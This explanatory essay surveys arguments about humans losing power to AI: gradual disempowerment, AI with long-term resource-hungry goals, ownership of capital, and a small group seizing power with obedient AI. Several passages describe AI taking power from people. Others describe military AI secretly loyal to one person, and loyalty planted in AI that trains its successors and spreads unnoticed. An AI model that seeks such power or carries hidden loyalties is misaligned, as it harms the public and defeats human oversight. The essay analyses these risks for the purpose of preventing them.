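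Davidson finds it even harder to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would lose their power. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and such a small group should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power to AI that does what people intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. He also thinks people could use AI to help them respond to a gradual problem as it appeared.

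The *Gradual Disempowerment* team has answered some of these points in online discussions. They argue that culture forms owners' tastes, so a system that produces most of the culture can influence what even the richest people want. They also expect a ministry's AI to serve the ministry more than the person at its head, much as Britain's tax office works in the name of a king who has almost no say over what it collects. If the AI obeyed a president personally instead, the country would move towards a dictatorship. Each of the few dozen leaders might accept a bargain that kept him rich and powerful for life and left AI in charge afterwards.

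The British monarchy is a weaker example of a peaceful handover of power than it looks. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Kings gave up much of their power after defeats or under the threat of another one. Later monarchs lost most of the rest without a war, but by then Parliament had shown that it could win one.

People might also resist long before they lost their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also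 doubts that people would lose influence in the same way everywhere, because laws differ so much between the United States, the European Union and China. He expects serious conflict and sudden changes of direction, perhaps before very advanced AI exists.

This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win. The machine-breakers of 1811 failed to stop the power loom. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect that kind of dependence to decline. Resistance is therefore likely to work better early on, while employers and governments still need people.

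The early stages may be hard to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams outperform people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values even while every team still includes people.

The argument that most people would lose influence is much stronger than the argument that everyone would. Davidson has good reason to ask how the last owners would lose control. But it may make little difference to a citizen without property or political connections whether influence has passed to AI or to those owners.

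### When AI's gain is a human loss

The argument so far doesn't require AI to seek power. Bales, by contrast, assumes that AI systems gain a great deal of power and don't care whether people flourish, and asks whether people would then lose power. More power for AI doesn't by itself mean less for people, since one party can gain power-to, the ability to achieve outcomes, without taking it from another.

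Different kinds of loss require different further conditions. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say over the direction of civilisation. Both become more likely if AI has goals that extend over long periods and need vast resources. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could use everything people own and treat even a small interruption as a threat, whereas an AI that has one minute to advise on a share trade has little reason to take over anything. Bales considers it an open question whether AI will have such long-term, resource-hungry goals.

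AI might also dominate people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. It would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone and points out that it may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might have nothing to gain from doing so. Even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to it, an AI might still take all the land and energy for its own goals.

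For an AI to have reason to attack people, force must also work better than cooperation. An AI that attacked would risk being shut down, and people would have other AI systems to help them fight back. It might do better to trade with people, as countries often do with their neighbours. But trade can create dependence, so a peaceful AI could still gain power over people.

In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI takes the rest of the Milky Way and builds a civilisation there. People could live as well as before and govern their own planet, but they would have almost no say in what that civilisation did. AI's share of influence would be close to 100%, even though nobody on Earth had lost anything. Whether this counts as a disaster depends partly on what the AI does with the galaxy.

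The case for a radical loss therefore also depends on some AI systems having very ambitious goals that people fail to control, being capable and numerous enough to achieve them, and gaining power in ways that take it from people. Bales notes that not all of his conditions have to hold, but he finds the arguments for them speculative and guesses that AI won't seek power without limit. The most plausible condition seems to be that people voluntarily hand AI a great deal of power, because businesses and governments would have the competitive reasons to do so that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

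### Could people keep control by owning the machines?

Davidson's case depends heavily on ownership, but owners of capital have lost power before. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Kulveit and colleagues cite, compares future human owners with the landed aristocracy during industrialisation. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Because factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, aristocrats seemed well placed to profit from them. But within a century or two they had lost most of their power, in some countries without violence.

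Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable kind of capital changed, because a factory could earn far more than a farm on the same land. Aristocrats couldn't buy a share of every new business, since founders knew much more about which ones would succeed and often expanded by reinvesting their own profits. Managers also made the daily decisions, however much the shareholders owned. Shareholders would have far less control if AI managed companies that worked faster than any shareholder could follow.

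Small losses also add up. If the original owners kept 99% of their share in each round of growth, they would have half of the economy after 69 rounds. If they kept only 50%, they would have about 3% after five rounds. Faster growth would bring these rounds closer together. The owners might still become much richer as their share shrank, just as many descendants of aristocrats now have comforts that no duke had in 1750.

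The comparison is limited in an important way because the law allowed industrialists to own the factories that helped them gain ground on the aristocracy, while AI systems have no right to own property by default. Whatever one owner loses would therefore normally go to another person or company. Lawmakers could change this, as the guest argues they should in AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). The law paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that even if companies called A-corps left AI controlling much of the economy, people would still have the vote and could use it to regulate AI and redistribute its wealth. Millidge likewise expects people's political power to outlast their economic power.

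Law and politics can protect owners only if the state continues to work for them. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, criticises economists for assuming that the basic structure of society will survive advanced AI. A property right has value because courts and police will act against anyone who violates it. If AI did the work of courts and police, every owner would depend on whoever controlled that AI. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI that replaces labour would give society less reason to care about people and further entrench existing powers.

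Ownership also does nothing for people who own nothing. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing the income from AI by how much control each one gives citizens over the machines:

| Proposal | What citizens receive | Their control over the machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular payments from the government | They elect politicians who can tax and regulate companies |
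| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the government owns | The government they elect can also vote as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | They can vote as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own equipment, which they can shut down | They can stop production directly |

The kill switch is meant to replace strikes, which let workers stop a factory by staying at home. Citizens who owned some of the robots could stop them by pressing a button. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous for critical infrastructure, but they include it to show what direct control would look like.

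Nearly every developed country already supports many people whose labour employers don't value much, especially the elderly. This is evidence that support can last without economic bargaining power, and a reason not to be too pessimistic about basic income. But most voters expect to grow old, and today's governments still need the workers whose taxes pay for pensions. Neither of these facts would protect a population in which almost nobody worked.

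### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

If AI did exactly what its users wanted but only a few people controlled the best systems, all of AI's influence would be delegated, and most people would have almost none of it.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a career guide by Rose Hadshar, explains why AI might allow a small group to gain extreme power. Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Employees can leave, object or talk to a journalist. A small group with an obedient AI workforce wouldn't have to persuade people to take part.

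Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power by three conditions. AI must give one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, that actor or group must use the power to do so, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that earned enormous profits for ten years and then lost its lead to a rival wouldn't meet this definition.

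A small group could use AI to seize power by force. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups can succeed because the rest of the army stands aside. If military AI were secretly loyal to a general or the head of an AI company, the plotters might need fewer than ten soldiers. Designers might also build this loyalty into AI that helps train its successors, and the loyalty could then spread to them before anyone noticed.

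A company could also become too rich for governments to control. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year, roughly half of world output, and a company with a monopoly on AI that could do most of their work might collect a large part of that money. Anyone trying to find out what was happening might have to ask an AI built by the same company. Hadshar expects force, wealth and control of information to be more dangerous together than separately.

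A dictatorship that relies on obedient AI could last much longer than past ones. Rulers have always depended on generals and officials who might turn against them, and every ruler has eventually died. Such AI could replace the generals and officials, and keep following a ruler's instructions after his death.

The AI industry is already quite concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of global computing capacity for AI. But these figures don't measure anyone's share of influence over the world. Nvidia doesn't decide what its customers do with their chips, and the three cloud companies compete with one another. No company yet earns 1% of world output.

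Power might stay spread out for other reasons too. AI that improves itself may not give its developer a lasting lead, and competition could give most people access to good models. Nearly everyone who is powerful today would lose if a single rival took over, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to obey the law, checking models for hidden loyalties and protecting whistleblowers. But some remedies could backfire. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but might make it easier for a president to do so.

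### How most people could gain influence

People with time, money or expertise have most of the say in many decisions today. If a town plans a new road, a resident who objects may have to read hundreds of pages and attend a meeting during working hours, while the construction company pays specialists to do the same. An AI delegate could read the plans for her, explain how the road would affect her street, find neighbours who agree and draft an objection. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates as one way to protect human influence. Davidson thinks many problems of oversight could be solved if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests.

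Suppose the 1,000 residents of a town have 40% of the influence over its planning, and ten companies have the other 60%. If AI delegates raised the residents' share to 70%, each resident's share would rise from 0.04% to 0.07%. Most of the influence might then run through AI, but almost everyone in the town would have more say, and only the ten companies would have less.

People might even gain control over results by letting AI make individual decisions. Davidson points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a serious mistake never to hand decisions to AI that was more capable and really served their interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Patients do something similar when they choose an operation but let the surgeon decide how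 to perform it.

The hopeful outcome has demanding requirements:

- **Loyalty.** A delegate has to serve its user even when its developer would earn more if it didn't. Independent auditors would need enough access to check this.
- **Equal quality.** If the construction company's AI is far better than the residents', the gap between them could grow. Access to some chatbot isn't enough.
- **Institutions that respond.** A council can ignore a thousand excellent objections unless residents can vote it out or challenge it in court.
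- **A way back.** People have to be able to change a delegate's instructions, replace it or take a decision themselves, and they need to understand enough to know when they should.
- **Independent means.** People who depend on one company or government for their whole income may be afraid to oppose it, however good their delegate is.

Loyalty is the hardest of these to define, because a delegate that talks to someone every day can change what that person wants. Even a perfectly loyal delegate might not be enough. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes.

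Each of these conditions could be met, and democracies already partly meet some of them. They would probably be easier to meet while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of sharing control over machines, but they warn that the number of politically possible options may start to fall.
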